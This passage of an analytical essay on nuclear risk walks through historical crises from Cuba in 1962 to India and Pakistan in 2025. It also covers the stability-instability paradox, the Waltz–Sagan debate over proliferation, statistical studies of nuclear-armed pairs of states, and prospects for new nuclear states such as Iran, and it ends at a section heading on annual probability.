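In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy considered bombing them, but on 22 October he instead announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. The blockade could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, but it put pressure on Khrushchev to withdraw them, partly by creating a confrontation at sea that either side might lose control of.

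The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied the American records and found close agreement with Schelling's theory, though he thought brinkmanship implied more eagerness to take risks. Powell reports Trachtenberg's conclusion that senior officials believed nuclear war could come without either side making a calculated decision to start one. They accepted some of that risk and manipulated it to influence Soviet choices.

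The most dangerous day was 27 October. Soviet officers in Cuba, acting without permission from Moscow, shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier favoured bombing an anti-aircraft site if this happened, but he did not order the strike. Submarine B-59 surfaced the same day.

An American invasion of Cuba would have been much more dangerous than its planners knew. The Soviet force there had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons, and Washington did not know that their warheads had arrived. Moscow had told the Soviet commander, General Issa Pliyev, not to use them without permission. Nobody can know whether his officers would have obeyed with American troops landing and contact with Moscow failing.

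That evening Kennedy's brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador in Washington. He repeated an offer not to invade Cuba and added privately that American missiles would leave Turkey within months. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles. The crisis ended without war because both leaders had begun to fear losing control more than they feared a compromise, and because they had several days to reach a deal. Keeping the promise about Turkey secret also made the deal easier for Kennedy to accept.

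According to Bunn, Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis had been one in three. In the worked example above, a crisis has only a one in 200 chance of leading to nuclear use. If Kennedy was even roughly right, one crisis like Cuba adds as much risk as dozens of ordinary ones.

### Kargil, 1999

Early in 1999, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir. Pakistan described them as local militants. A few generals had planned the operation, and accounts differ on how much the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, knew. India discovered the intruders in May and spent about two months driving them back, in fighting that killed about a thousand soldiers, possibly more.

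India used its air force but ordered it not to cross the Line of Control, although attacking supply routes on the other side would have made the fighting easier. On 4 July Sharif met President Bill Clinton in Washington and agreed to withdraw. Bruce Riedel, a Clinton adviser, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs of Pakistan preparing nuclear missiles and that Clinton confronted Sharif about them. Pakistani officials have denied any such preparations, so the nuclear danger at Kargil remains uncertain.

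Pakistan was losing, which is when limited nuclear use might seem attractive, but it was losing only hilltops it had taken a few months earlier. Because India stayed on its own side of the line, Pakistan's army and cities were not in danger. Pakistan could also withdraw the fighters without formally admitting defeat, because it had claimed they were militants.

### The 50 percent estimate in Ukraine, 2022

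Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and by autumn Ukrainian troops were pushing the Russians back. American agencies then estimated the 50 percent chance of Russian nuclear use described earlier. Accounts disagree about what would have triggered nuclear use. Bunn says the trigger was a threat to Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying The New York Times, reports that the estimate was 5 to 10 percent until American intelligence intercepted a conversation in which the Russian general Sergei Surovikin discussed using nuclear weapons. The estimate then rose to 50 percent if Russian defences collapsed. *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine* reports that in Bob Woodward's book *War*, the trigger is the encirclement of 30,000 Russian troops in the southern city of Kherson.

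In all three versions, the 50 percent is the chance of nuclear use if Russian defences collapsed, a condition that popular retellings often leave out. If the defences had one chance in five of collapsing, and the risk was 5 percent if they held, the overall chance of nuclear use would have been 14 percent, which is still extraordinarily high. *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* recalls that William Burns, then director of the CIA, later said there had been "a genuine risk" that autumn.

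The simplest explanation for why Russia did not use nuclear weapons is that the collapse never came. Russia withdrew its troops from Kherson across the Dnipro river in good order by 11 November, and Ukraine did not reach Crimea. American warnings may also have helped. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called his Russian counterpart on 21 October, and Burns met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara on 14 November to argue against nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says*. Burns's meeting came too late to explain the orderly withdrawal. Because the condition was never met, the outcome doesn't show whether 50 percent was a good estimate.

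Both sides used threats that left something to chance. According to *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023), Putin manipulated uncertainty to deter NATO from supporting Ukraine, while President Joe Biden tried to help Ukraine without getting into a war with Russia. American officials also kept their threats vague. D'Ambruoso quotes one who said "all bets are off" if Russia used nuclear weapons. He thinks the vagueness was wise because a promise of nuclear retaliation would have been hard to believe when Russia had more at stake in Ukraine.

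Analysts disagree about how well Putin's threats worked. Echevarria argues in *Weaponizing Risk* (2025) that Western analysts underestimate Russian deterrence. A policy brief from CIDP, a research centre at Queen's University in Canada, concludes that two Russian attempts at brinkmanship mostly failed because the allies responded calmly but firmly. There is evidence for both views. NATO sent no troops to fight, but its members sent weapons, and Russia was wary of attacking the supply lines inside NATO countries.

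The United States also became less cautious over time. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) describes how it moved from helping Ukraine defend itself to supplying intelligence that Ukraine used in finding and hitting targets. Washington could not always control how Ukrainian forces used this intelligence. A Ukrainian commander, who served neither the American nor the Russian government, could therefore raise the risk of war between them.

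In November 2024, after Biden allowed Ukraine to fire American missiles deep into Russia, the Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'unlikely' to launch nuclear attack despite Putin's threats, US intelligence says* reported that, according to people familiar with the intelligence, the decision had not made a nuclear attack more likely. This suggests that Russia's real threshold for nuclear use was higher than Putin's threats implied, but it does not show where the threshold was. A government that keeps testing it could cross it before learning where it is.

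### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any part in the attack. Fifteen days later India launched its first strikes. The table uses Indian time.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May, after 1 a.m. | India strikes nine sites that it links to militants; Pakistan shoots down several Indian aircraft |
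| Night of 7–8 May | Drones from Pakistan probe Indian air defences |
| 8 May, morning | Indian drones attack air-defence radars in Pakistan |
| 9 May, 9.30 p.m. | US Vice President J. D. Vance calls India's prime minister, Narendra Modi |
| 10 May, early hours | India strikes at least 11 military sites, including Nur Khan airbase; Pakistan fires short-range ballistic missiles |
| 10 May, 8 a.m. | News breaks that Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority |
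| 10 May, about 11 a.m. | Pakistan's defence minister says no meeting is scheduled |
| 10 May, 3.30 p.m. | The two countries' directors of military operations agree a ceasefire by telephone |

The conflict could have ended after the first day. India had hit its targets and avoided Pakistani military bases, and Pakistan had shown that it could shoot down Indian aircraft in response. Pakistan claimed six, and Clary's Stimson Center paper finds evidence for up to four. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that these losses were not enough to deter another Indian attack.

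Each side then struggled to see its own moves as the other saw them. Pakistan publicly denied the drone attack of 7–8 May, so many Pakistanis saw India's response the next morning as new aggression. India called that response proportionate, but it included a strike on a radar in Lahore, Pakistan's second-largest city.

The most dangerous target was probably Nur Khan, which is close to the capital and just over a kilometre from the offices of the division that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former officials from the two countries, and former Indian officers told her that India did not intend the strike as an attack on nuclear facilities. One said it was meant to show that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. A Pakistani leader could have read it as a threat to cut the army off from its nuclear weapons. This is the combination of inadvertent escalation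 and entanglement that Posen and Acton warned about, although Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

Vance made his call several hours before the strike on Nur Khan, which doesn't fit some reports that the strike alarmed Washington into acting. Only a day before the call, he had said that the war was "none of our business". Clary suggests that American intelligence may have seen preparations to fire ballistic missiles or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces, but the evidence is not public.

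The announcement about the National Command Authority was the clearest nuclear signal of the crisis. The BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* (2025) calls it a calculated reminder of Pakistan's nuclear capability. It may have been aimed mainly at Washington. Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, argues in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that nuclear threats in South Asia are often rhetoric meant to make the danger seem greater, and that India and Pakistan may need outsiders to help them back down without losing face. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, at about the time of the announcement. He probably secured Munir's agreement to seek a ceasefire in that call, or in one with Pakistan's foreign minister soon afterwards. India insists it agreed to the ceasefire directly with Pakistan.

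Several things kept the fighting from going further. Neither side sent ground forces across the international border or, as far as anyone knows, aimed at the other's nuclear weapons. A 1988 agreement not to attack nuclear facilities held, as The Wire noted. Fewer than 200 people died, and Pakistan was in no danger of collapse. Both sides declared victory, since Pakistan could claim to have hit back and India to have punished terrorism. Clary concludes in a Stimson Center paper that both sides calibrated their escalation carefully, even when they surprised each other.

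This success may make the next crisis worse. India's response has grown from a raid across the Line of Control in 2016 to an air strike in 2019 and missile attacks on major airbases in 2025. One of McClafferty's interviewees expected the next confrontation to start where the 2025 one ended. If so, the chance that a crisis becomes a war is rising, and an estimate based on the average since 1998 is too low.

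Pakistan has since announced a new army rocket force armed with conventional missiles. The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) describes the force as creating more room for conventional war rather than nuclear confrontation. The force could spare a Pakistani leader the choice between defeat and nuclear use. But it would also make large missile exchanges easier to start, and India might struggle to tell whether an approaching missile carried a nuclear warhead.

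### Does confidence at the top permit fighting below?

If two states are sure that nuclear war would be suicidal, each may feel safe enough to start a small war. This is the stability-instability paradox, which strategists associate with a 1965 essay by Glenn Snyder. During the Cold War, American planners worried that the Soviet Union might invade Western Europe, believing that neither side would dare to use nuclear weapons. Scholars still disagree about whether the 1998 nuclear tests emboldened Pakistan at Kargil or the war happened in spite of them.

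The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald treat this as one of four kinds of nuclear crisis. They sort crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation.

| | Escalation easy to control | Escalation hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Weak incentives for first use | Stability-instability | Brinkmanship |
| Strong incentives for first use | Staircase | Firestorm |

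Leaders in a staircase crisis may escalate to nuclear use one deliberate step at a time, while in a firestorm crisis both sides fear a first strike and neither can stop what follows. McClafferty places the May 2025 crisis in the stability-instability group, with some brinkmanship around the strike on Nur Khan. The 1962 Cuban crisis is a better example of brinkmanship.

Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, a draft paper, tested the paradox with a model and with historical data. In the model, either of two states can start a conventional war, after which both choose at the same moment whether to launch a nuclear first strike. A state keeps the war conventional if:

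p − c > b − n(1 − b)

p is a state's chance of winning the conventional war, and c is the cost of fighting it. b is the state's chance of winning a nuclear war if it strikes first, and n measures how costly a nuclear war would be. Victory is worth 1. If p is 0.5, c is 0.1 and n is 10, the conventional war is worth 0.4, and a first strike is better only if b is above about 0.95. In practice, the strike would have to destroy nearly all of the opponent's weapons. If either state has such an advantage, both know that a conventional war would turn nuclear, so neither starts one. Removing that advantage makes conventional war possible again.

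Kroenig and Trager examined every pair of nuclear-armed states in every year from 1950 to 1992, which gave 624 observations. They called a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a militarised dispute in 10 percent of years and unstable pairs in 4 percent. After controlling for distance, trade, democracy and conventional strength, they estimated that stability raised the chance of a dispute by 952 percent.

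That figure looks more precise than it is. It compares an annual chance of 0.05 percent (with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 0.4 percent) with one of 0.5 percent (almost zero to 3.4 percent). The data end before Kargil and contain only 46 disputes, counting threats and shows of force as well as fighting. Disputes might also cause stability instead of the reverse, because countries that expect trouble might build more secure arsenals. Kroenig and Trager checked for this in two ways, including leaving out the main nuclear rivals, and the link remained. The simple comparison of 10 percent with 4 percent is probably safer to remember.

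The model also leaves out the important possibility of accidental nuclear war, because it assumes both states know exactly when a war would turn nuclear. Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that if nuclear war can happen by chance, an unstable nuclear balance may sometimes encourage conventional conflict, because a weaker state can count on a stronger one to hold back for fear of losing control.

The paradox matters for nuclear risk because stability makes disputes more common but makes each one less likely to lead to nuclear use. If disputes become two and a half times as common, as the simple comparison suggests, the chance that a dispute leads to nuclear use has to fall by more than 60 percent before the total risk goes down. If they become ten times as common, that chance has to fall by more than 90 percent. Secure arsenals might well reduce it that much, since they remove most of the reason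 to strike first. Kroenig and Trager still recommend strategic stability, with stronger conventional forces to deal with the smaller conflicts.

Pakistan takes the opposite approach. McClafferty reports that many Pakistani experts reject the idea that limited wars are still possible between nuclear-armed states, and Pakistan's policy is to rule such wars out by warning that a conventional attack could lead to nuclear use. This may prevent some wars, but it makes any war that breaks out more dangerous. If the policy halved the chance of war and tripled the chance that a war turned nuclear, the total risk of nuclear use would rise by half.

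## Does another nuclear-armed state raise or lower the risk?

If a tenth state acquired nuclear weapons and was as likely to use them as each of the other nine, the risk from each state would have to fall by about a tenth to keep the total risk the same. Kenneth Waltz expected nuclear weapons to make states far more cautious than that, but Scott Sagan doubted that a leader's caution would reach the people who handle the weapons.

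### Waltz's case for a slow spread

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons make it much harder for leaders to justify gambling on war, because they can see what a few warheads would do to their cities without closely estimating the enemy's strength. Before nuclear weapons, he wrote, many leaders misjudged who would win, and even defeat often looked bearable. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped for victory, although each thought their forces were about equal. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States hoping that Americans would tire of the war and accept a compromise.

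He concluded that nuclear-armed enemies would fight only over small gains, since a state facing a large loss might use its weapons. They would also have less reason to conquer land for protection. And because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack, a poor country could be as safe as a rich one.

Waltz also answered common fears about unstable states. He argued that their governments are unlikely to build nuclear weapons, because the work takes many years and soldiers are more useful against a coup. If a nuclear-armed state later fell into civil war, he expected the factions to have few targets. He admitted that one side might still fire at the other's stronghold, but thought this kind of nuclear use was the least likely to spread to other countries.

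Waltz counted seven nuclear-armed states in 1981 and expected that there would someday be "ten or twelve or eighteen". Since then, only Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons and kept them. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them. Waltz's argument has therefore had few new tests.

### Equal arsenals and small ones

In Bueno de Mesquita and Riker's 1982 model, the risk of nuclear use falls to zero once every country is armed, so they favoured giving nuclear weapons to selected states that faced nuclear-armed enemies. They assumed that the danger lies between pairs of states where only one has nuclear weapons. This fits the only nuclear attacks in history, since Japan could not retaliate in 1945.

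In the model, pairs of nuclear-armed states are perfectly safe. Suppose instead that the risk in such a pair is a fraction f of the risk in a pair where only one side has the weapons. In the earlier region of ten countries, one armed country makes nine pairs with only one side armed, while ten armed countries make 45 pairs with both sides armed. Arming everyone is then safer than leaving one country with a monopoly only if 45f is less than 9, so f must be below one fifth. Even then, the risk would be higher partway through the region's arming. With five countries armed, it is at least 25/9, or nearly three times, what it was with one.

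Jordan Seng argued in a 1997 article, *Less Is More*, that new nuclear-armed states could control their weapons more easily than the superpowers did. A government with ten or twenty weapons can hide them instead of keeping them ready to fire within minutes. If it trusts the hiding places, it doesn't need to launch on warning of an attack or give commanders advance permission to use the weapons. The leader can personally choose the few people who handle them.

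Hiding works less well if the enemy is good at searching. If an attacker had a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each weapon, independently of the others, it would have a 35 percent chance of destroying an entire arsenal of ten. Against 50 weapons, the chance would be about 0.5 percent. A government that worries about this has a strong reason to build more, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so. The advantage Seng describes may last only for a state's first years with nuclear weapons. North Korea's plan for a strike if Kim loses command suggests that a small arsenal isn't always tightly controlled.

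### Sagan's reply

In his half of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book with Waltz first published in 1995, Sagan argues that leaders act through large organisations, which follow routines, settle for the first acceptable option and protect their own interests. A state may therefore do things that no sensible leader would choose. Sagan does not argue that leaders of new nuclear-armed states are less rational than others.

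Waltz and Sagan agree that stable deterrence has three conditions. No state may attack a rival that is still building its first weapons. Each side must have a second-strike force, meaning weapons that can survive an attack and strike back. And nobody may use a weapon by accident or without permission. Waltz expects states to meet these conditions because doing so is obviously in their interest, while Sagan expects military organisations to get in the way.

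Sagan gives five reasons why officers are more likely than civilians to favour preventive war. They tend to think that war will come sooner or later, so it is better to fight while they are ahead. They learn to define victory in military terms and give less weight to diplomatic or moral costs. They like offensive plans, which let them choose the time and place. They plan one stage at a time. They also regard the world after the war as the politicians' job. In 1950 the head of the US Air War College, Orvil Anderson, said publicly that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to, and the Air Force suspended him. The episode supports Sagan's view of officers and illustrates how civilian control can restrain them.

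Routines can make weapons easier to find. In 1962 Soviet troops laid out missile sites in Cuba in the same pattern they used at home, which helped American analysts recognise them. Sagan also expected accidents, for the reasons he gave in his study of American nuclear safety. He thought all these problems would be worse in countries where the army rules, or where a government that fears a coup promotes officers for loyalty instead of competence.

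Sagan would like the United States and Russia to copy some new nuclear-armed states, which keep few weapons, store the components apart and put civilians in charge of the warheads. He and Seng therefore largely agree about what a safe arsenal looks like, but they disagree about whether armies will leave these arrangements in place.

### How the premises hold up

The record since 1945 gives some support to each side.

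| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Waltz: states do not attack a nuclear-armed state | No country has tried to conquer one | Egypt attacked Israeli forces in 1973, Argentina seized the Falklands in 1982, and Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024 |
| Waltz: nuclear-armed states avoid fighting each other | No full-scale war between two of them | Fighting in 1969, 1999 and 2025 |
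| Waltz: a force that can survive an attack is easy to build | Nobody has tried to disarm a nuclear-armed rival | Owners of small arsenals keep enlarging them |
| Sagan: officers push for preventive war | Some American officers did in the early Cold War | Civilian leaders ordered most of the known attacks on nuclear programmes |
| Sagan: organisations lose control of weapons | Many accidents, and India's stray missile in 2022 | No known unauthorised nuclear use |

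Waltz's premises have held for large wars but not for small ones. In 1998 Devin Hagerty, a scholar of South Asia, wrote that no law of international relations was more "ironclad" than the rule that nuclear-armed states do not fight wars with one another. The Kargil war between India and Pakistan began the next year. As Knopf notes, Waltz later accepted that nuclear-armed states may fight limited wars, but argued that fear of nuclear war would keep those wars limited.

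Knopf's most original objection is that a first strike can be rational even if some of the enemy's weapons would survive it. Suppose a leader expects to lose twelve cities if the enemy attacks first, but only six if he strikes first and destroys half the enemy's missiles. Suppose also that the enemy is either about to attack or never will. If the chance that it is about to attack is s, the leader would lose 12s cities on average by waiting and six by striking, so striking looks better when s is above one half. If a first strike would leave the enemy able to destroy only two cities, the threshold drops to one in six.

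Waltz wrote that no advantage from striking first was worth losing half a dozen cities. That is true of an attack in calm times, but a leader who expects to lose twelve cities if he waits may think that striking first would save six. Small arsenals make this reasoning more tempting because a first strike can destroy a larger share of them.

Secrecy creates another problem. A state close to its first weapon has good reason to hide its progress, since its enemies might attack to stop it, but a weapon they don't know about can't deter them. Knopf notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein ordered a rush to finish a nuclear device, which he meant to use against Israel if foreign troops marched on Baghdad. His engineers needed at least a few more months, and the American government apparently did not know how close they were. If they had finished in time, the coalition could have triggered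 a nuclear attack by crossing a line it did not know about.

### When nearly always right is not enough

Peter Feaver, quoted by Knopf, imagined a theory of deterrence that predicted peace correctly 99.5 percent of the time. Such a theory would be among the best in social science. But if deterrence failed in one crisis in 200, there would be a 22 percent chance of at least one failure in 50 crises.

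Whether this risk is worth taking depends on how much war nuclear weapons prevent. Suppose that two regional rivals without nuclear weapons would fight a war every 50 years, and that each war would kill 100,000 people, an average of 2,000 a year. If nuclear weapons halved the number of wars, they would save an average of 1,000 lives a year. Even a one-in-20,000 chance each year of a nuclear war that killed 20 million people would cancel this gain.

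The calculation is different for great powers. A war like the Second World War, killing 60 million people once a century, would average 600,000 deaths a year. If nuclear weapons halved the chance of such a war, they would save 300,000 lives a year. A nuclear war that killed 300 million people would cancel that gain only if its yearly chance reached 0.1 percent. Waltz drew much of his evidence from the Cold War, where his argument is strongest. It is weaker for regional rivals because their conventional wars would usually be much smaller.

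Ukraine is a hard case for people who think another nuclear-armed state raises the risk. It gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, though the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued at the time that it should keep a deterrent against Russia. A working Ukrainian arsenal might have prevented Russia's 2022 invasion, which led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. But Moscow held the launch codes, so Ukraine would have needed time to gain control of the weapons, and Russia might have attacked during that time.

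### Dangers that need a third state

Some dangers arise only among three or more actors. Nine states form 84 groups of three and ten form 120, so a tenth state increases the number of these groups by 43 percent, compared with 25 percent for pairs. Most groups of three, like most pairs, are harmless.

One danger of having more nuclear-armed states is that a country under attack could blame the wrong one. When only the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, either would have known who had attacked it. Today a missile from a submarine, or a bomb hidden on a ship, could have come from several countries. Suppose a bomb destroys a port during a crisis, and the government is 80 percent sure that its current opponent is responsible. If that estimate is sound, immediate retaliation has a one in five chance of hitting the wrong country. Scientists could learn a lot about the bomb from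 its radioactive debris, but perhaps not before the government decides whether to retaliate.

A third party might also deliberately provoke a war between two others, which strategists call a catalytic war. No one is known to have tried this with a nuclear weapon. But gunmen who attacked India's parliament in December 2001 brought India and Pakistan to the edge of war, whether or not they meant to. South Africa had a milder plan for its small arsenal. If seriously threatened, it would reveal the weapons to Western governments, hoping that they would step in.

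A nuclear-armed state can also draw its allies into a nuclear war. Waltz thought Britain and France kept nuclear weapons partly to trigger the use of American ones, because they doubted that the United States would risk its own cities for Europe. Soviet leaders had to fear decisions in London and Paris as well as in Washington, which strengthened deterrence. But a British or French decision could also pull the United States into a nuclear war.

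Finally, an arms build-up in one rivalry can prompt a build-up in another. China armed itself against the United States and the Soviet Union, India armed itself partly against China, and Waltz predicted in 1981 that Pakistan would probably follow. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that such chain reactions are more common than many scholars believe. Only India built an arsenal in response to China's first test in 1964, but Miller attributes this largely to American efforts to stop other countries from doing the same. If he is right, the small number of nuclear-armed states is weak evidence that other countries would not follow the next one to arm.

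### The Soviet-Chinese crisis of 1969

Several of these effects appeared when the Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969. On 2 March, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri river, and killed dozens of them. According to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010), Mao Zedong wanted to discourage Soviet pressure with one sharp blow. Soviet leaders instead saw a hostile government becoming more aggressive, and the fighting continued for months.

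Gerson finds little sign that nuclear weapons influenced China's decision to attack Soviet forces. That is a problem for Waltz, who cited China and the Soviet Union as bitter neighbours made careful by nuclear weapons.

Moscow used nuclear threats to press China for talks about the border. China dismissed the threats in Soviet newspapers and broadcasts in March 1969. That summer, Soviet officials began asking foreigners how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) includes the American record of one such conversation, held on 18 August between Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, and William Stearman of the State Department. Stearman answered that the United States would be concerned and would want to stay out. A few years earlier, American officials had sounded out Moscow about joint action against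 China's nuclear programme.

US officials disagreed about what the question meant. Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon that the chance of a Soviet strike on the nuclear sites was "substantially less than fifty-fifty". Kissinger noted that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". He also feared that Moscow was trying to make China believe the Americans were involved in the plan.

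On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that the Soviet Union had been asking other governments about an attack on China. Gerson thinks this did more than anything else to convince China that the threat was real, although a bloody Soviet ambush two weeks earlier had already alarmed Mao. China soon agreed to negotiate. If Gerson is right, a third state made one nuclear-armed state's threat against another believable by talking to the press.

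The threat then frightened Chinese leaders so much that they came to suspect the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By mid-October they had left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, which Gerson describes as the only such order it had ever given. Nixon's secret alert over Vietnam was under way in the same weeks. Soviet officers who noticed both alerts could easily have concluded that China and the United States were acting together.

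A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that Nixon had threatened to destroy more than 130 Soviet cities and bases if Moscow attacked China. Gerson found nothing in the American archives to support this. The closest he found was advice to raise the alert level of American forces if the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons on China, which could still have brought a third arsenal into the crisis.

Optimists count 1969 as a success because China's new and tiny arsenal should have invited a Soviet attack and none came. State Department analysts thought Moscow would hesitate both because it could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, which is Waltz's argument, and because an attack might lead to a long war with China. China itself had little confidence in its few nuclear weapons and relied mainly on its enormous army to deter the Soviet Union, a protection few future nuclear-armed states will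 have.

### What the statistics measure

Political scientists have also tried to settle the debate by counting conflicts. They usually take every pair of countries in every year, note whether neither, one or both had nuclear weapons, and compare how often each group had disputes or wars.

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that disputes and wars were more likely when only one side had nuclear weapons, but that war was about 2.7 million times less likely when both did. *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation* (Bell and Miller 2013) reported that a computational error had inflated the second effect by a factor of several million.

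In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Bell and Miller used other methods and found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs, nor significantly more or less likely to have small clashes. Pairs with one nuclear-armed state had more low-level conflict but no more wars, apparently because states expand their interests after they get the weapons. The finding about low-level conflict weakens, and a deterrent effect reappears, when the analysis allows for lasting differences between pairs of countries.

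Michael Horowitz found in a separate 2009 study that new nuclear-armed states are more prone to disputes than those that have had the weapons for longer. China's conduct in 1969 fits this pattern. If newcomers are dangerous mainly in their first years, a slow spread is safer than a fast one, as Waltz thought, but each newcomer still brings a dangerous period.

These studies disagree partly because there are so few nuclear-armed pairs to study. The table gives numbers for 1954 to 2010 from *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021). A pair-year is one pair of countries in one year, and a higher conflict level means more hostility and more deaths.

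| Who has nuclear weapons | Pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |

Pairs of nuclear-armed countries had 25 times as much conflict as pairs without nuclear weapons, but the weapons did not necessarily cause it. The countries that build nuclear weapons are those that expect wars, and most pairs without the weapons, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about. India and Pakistan alone account for about a quarter of the conflict among nuclear-armed pairs but only 2 percent of the pair-years.

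The choice of comparison can decide whether a peaceful record counts as evidence for deterrence. If an ordinary pair of countries goes to war once in 5,000 years, there is an 80 percent chance of seeing no wars in 1,115 pair-years even if nuclear weapons have no effect. If similar rivals without nuclear weapons would fight once in 200 years, the chance is only 0.4 percent, and a peaceful record would be strong evidence for deterrence. Kroenig and Trager avoided this problem by comparing nuclear-armed pairs only with one another, but their comparison can't show what would have happened without the weapons.

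Bailo and Goldsmith tried to build better comparisons. For India and Pakistan, they combined the records of other pairs of countries into an artificial pair whose conflicts closely matched theirs before 1990, when they date Pakistan's nuclear capability. After 1990, India and Pakistan fought more than the artificial pair. China and India did not fight more than their own artificial counterpart, and neither did the United States and North Korea. The India-Pakistan result is also uncertain, because the insurgency in Kashmir began at almost the same time as Pakistan's nuclear capability and could explain the extra fighting.

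*Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added indirect conflicts to the usual data and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. Some of the violence may therefore have moved to other countries instead of disappearing.

None of these studies measures the chance of nuclear use, because no nuclear-armed state has ever used a nuclear weapon against another. They cover disputes and wars, which are only the early stages of one route to nuclear use. A new nuclear-armed state could fight fewer wars and still raise the total risk through accidents and false warnings, which these data leave out. It could also have more disputes and lower the risk, if its leaders became careful enough to stop each one early.

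### Iran and the states that might follow

On this evidence, a new nuclear-armed state probably makes itself safer from invasion but raises the world's risk of nuclear use, especially just before and just after it gets the weapons. The argument that the risk rises is based more on the known ways things go wrong than on statistics. Iran could be the next state to go through this dangerous period.

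Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States was at war with Iran again in the spring of 2026. Sagan was right that a state is in danger while it is close to a weapon, but civilian leaders ordered these attacks, so military bias was not the main cause. Waltz had thought such attacks unlikely because the attacker must be ready to repeat them or occupy the country. This did not prevent an attack, but Waltz was right about the difficulty, since the second war came within a year of the first. *Unfair fights*, a study of preventive conflict, finds that such attacks are more likely when the attacker starts out much stronger, which may explain why the difficulty did not deter Israel and the United States.

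Before the first war, international inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten weapons after further enrichment. They lost track of it when the bombing began. Iranian leaders may conclude that they need a weapon to prevent a third war and should build it in secret. It is therefore reasonable to guess, as Matthew Bunn does, that the wars made an Iranian bomb within ten years more likely, although the attacks also destroyed equipment and killed scientists.

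Waltz argued in 2012 that an Iranian bomb would make the Middle East more stable by balancing Israel's nuclear arsenal. In the long run, it might deter attacks on Iran. But Iran's first few weapons would be vulnerable, Israel would have only minutes to judge whether a warning of attack was real, and both governments would remember recent attacks. These conditions would make a first strike more tempting, so the early years could be much more dangerous than Waltz's argument implies.

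Saudi Arabia could be the next country to seek nuclear weapons. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, has said more than once that his country would want a nuclear weapon if Iran got one. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan. Pakistan's defence minister first suggested it might cover nuclear protection, then said nuclear weapons were not part of it. If Pakistan did extend such protection, a war between Iran and Saudi Arabia could involve Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state whose main rival is India.

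In Europe and East Asia, the debate is mostly about whether the United States would still defend its allies. In March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should look at options related to nuclear weapons, while also discussing protection by France. A Polish bomb would make Russia more cautious about invading, but Russia would have a strong reason to attack before the bomb was ready. Such an attack could bring in the rest of NATO.

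Polls regularly find that about seven in ten South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. South Korea already faces a nuclear-armed enemy, so its arsenal would add less to existing quarrels than an Iranian one. But it would add another leader able to start a nuclear war on the peninsula, and it might lead Japan to reconsider its own position on nuclear weapons. South Korea is a rich democracy under civilian control, the kind of country that should worry Sagan least. Yet in December 2024 its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers into parliament, which voted the order down within hours. If South Korea had had nuclear weapons and given its president sole authority to use them, as the United States does, he could also have ordered a nuclear strike that night.

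## What the annual probability might be

Most of the examples so far assumed an invented 0.1 percent chance per year that each state would use a nuclear weapon. The real probability is hard to estimate because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Published estimates range from about one in 5,000 to about one in 30 per year, partly because they are for different events.

### The record since 1945

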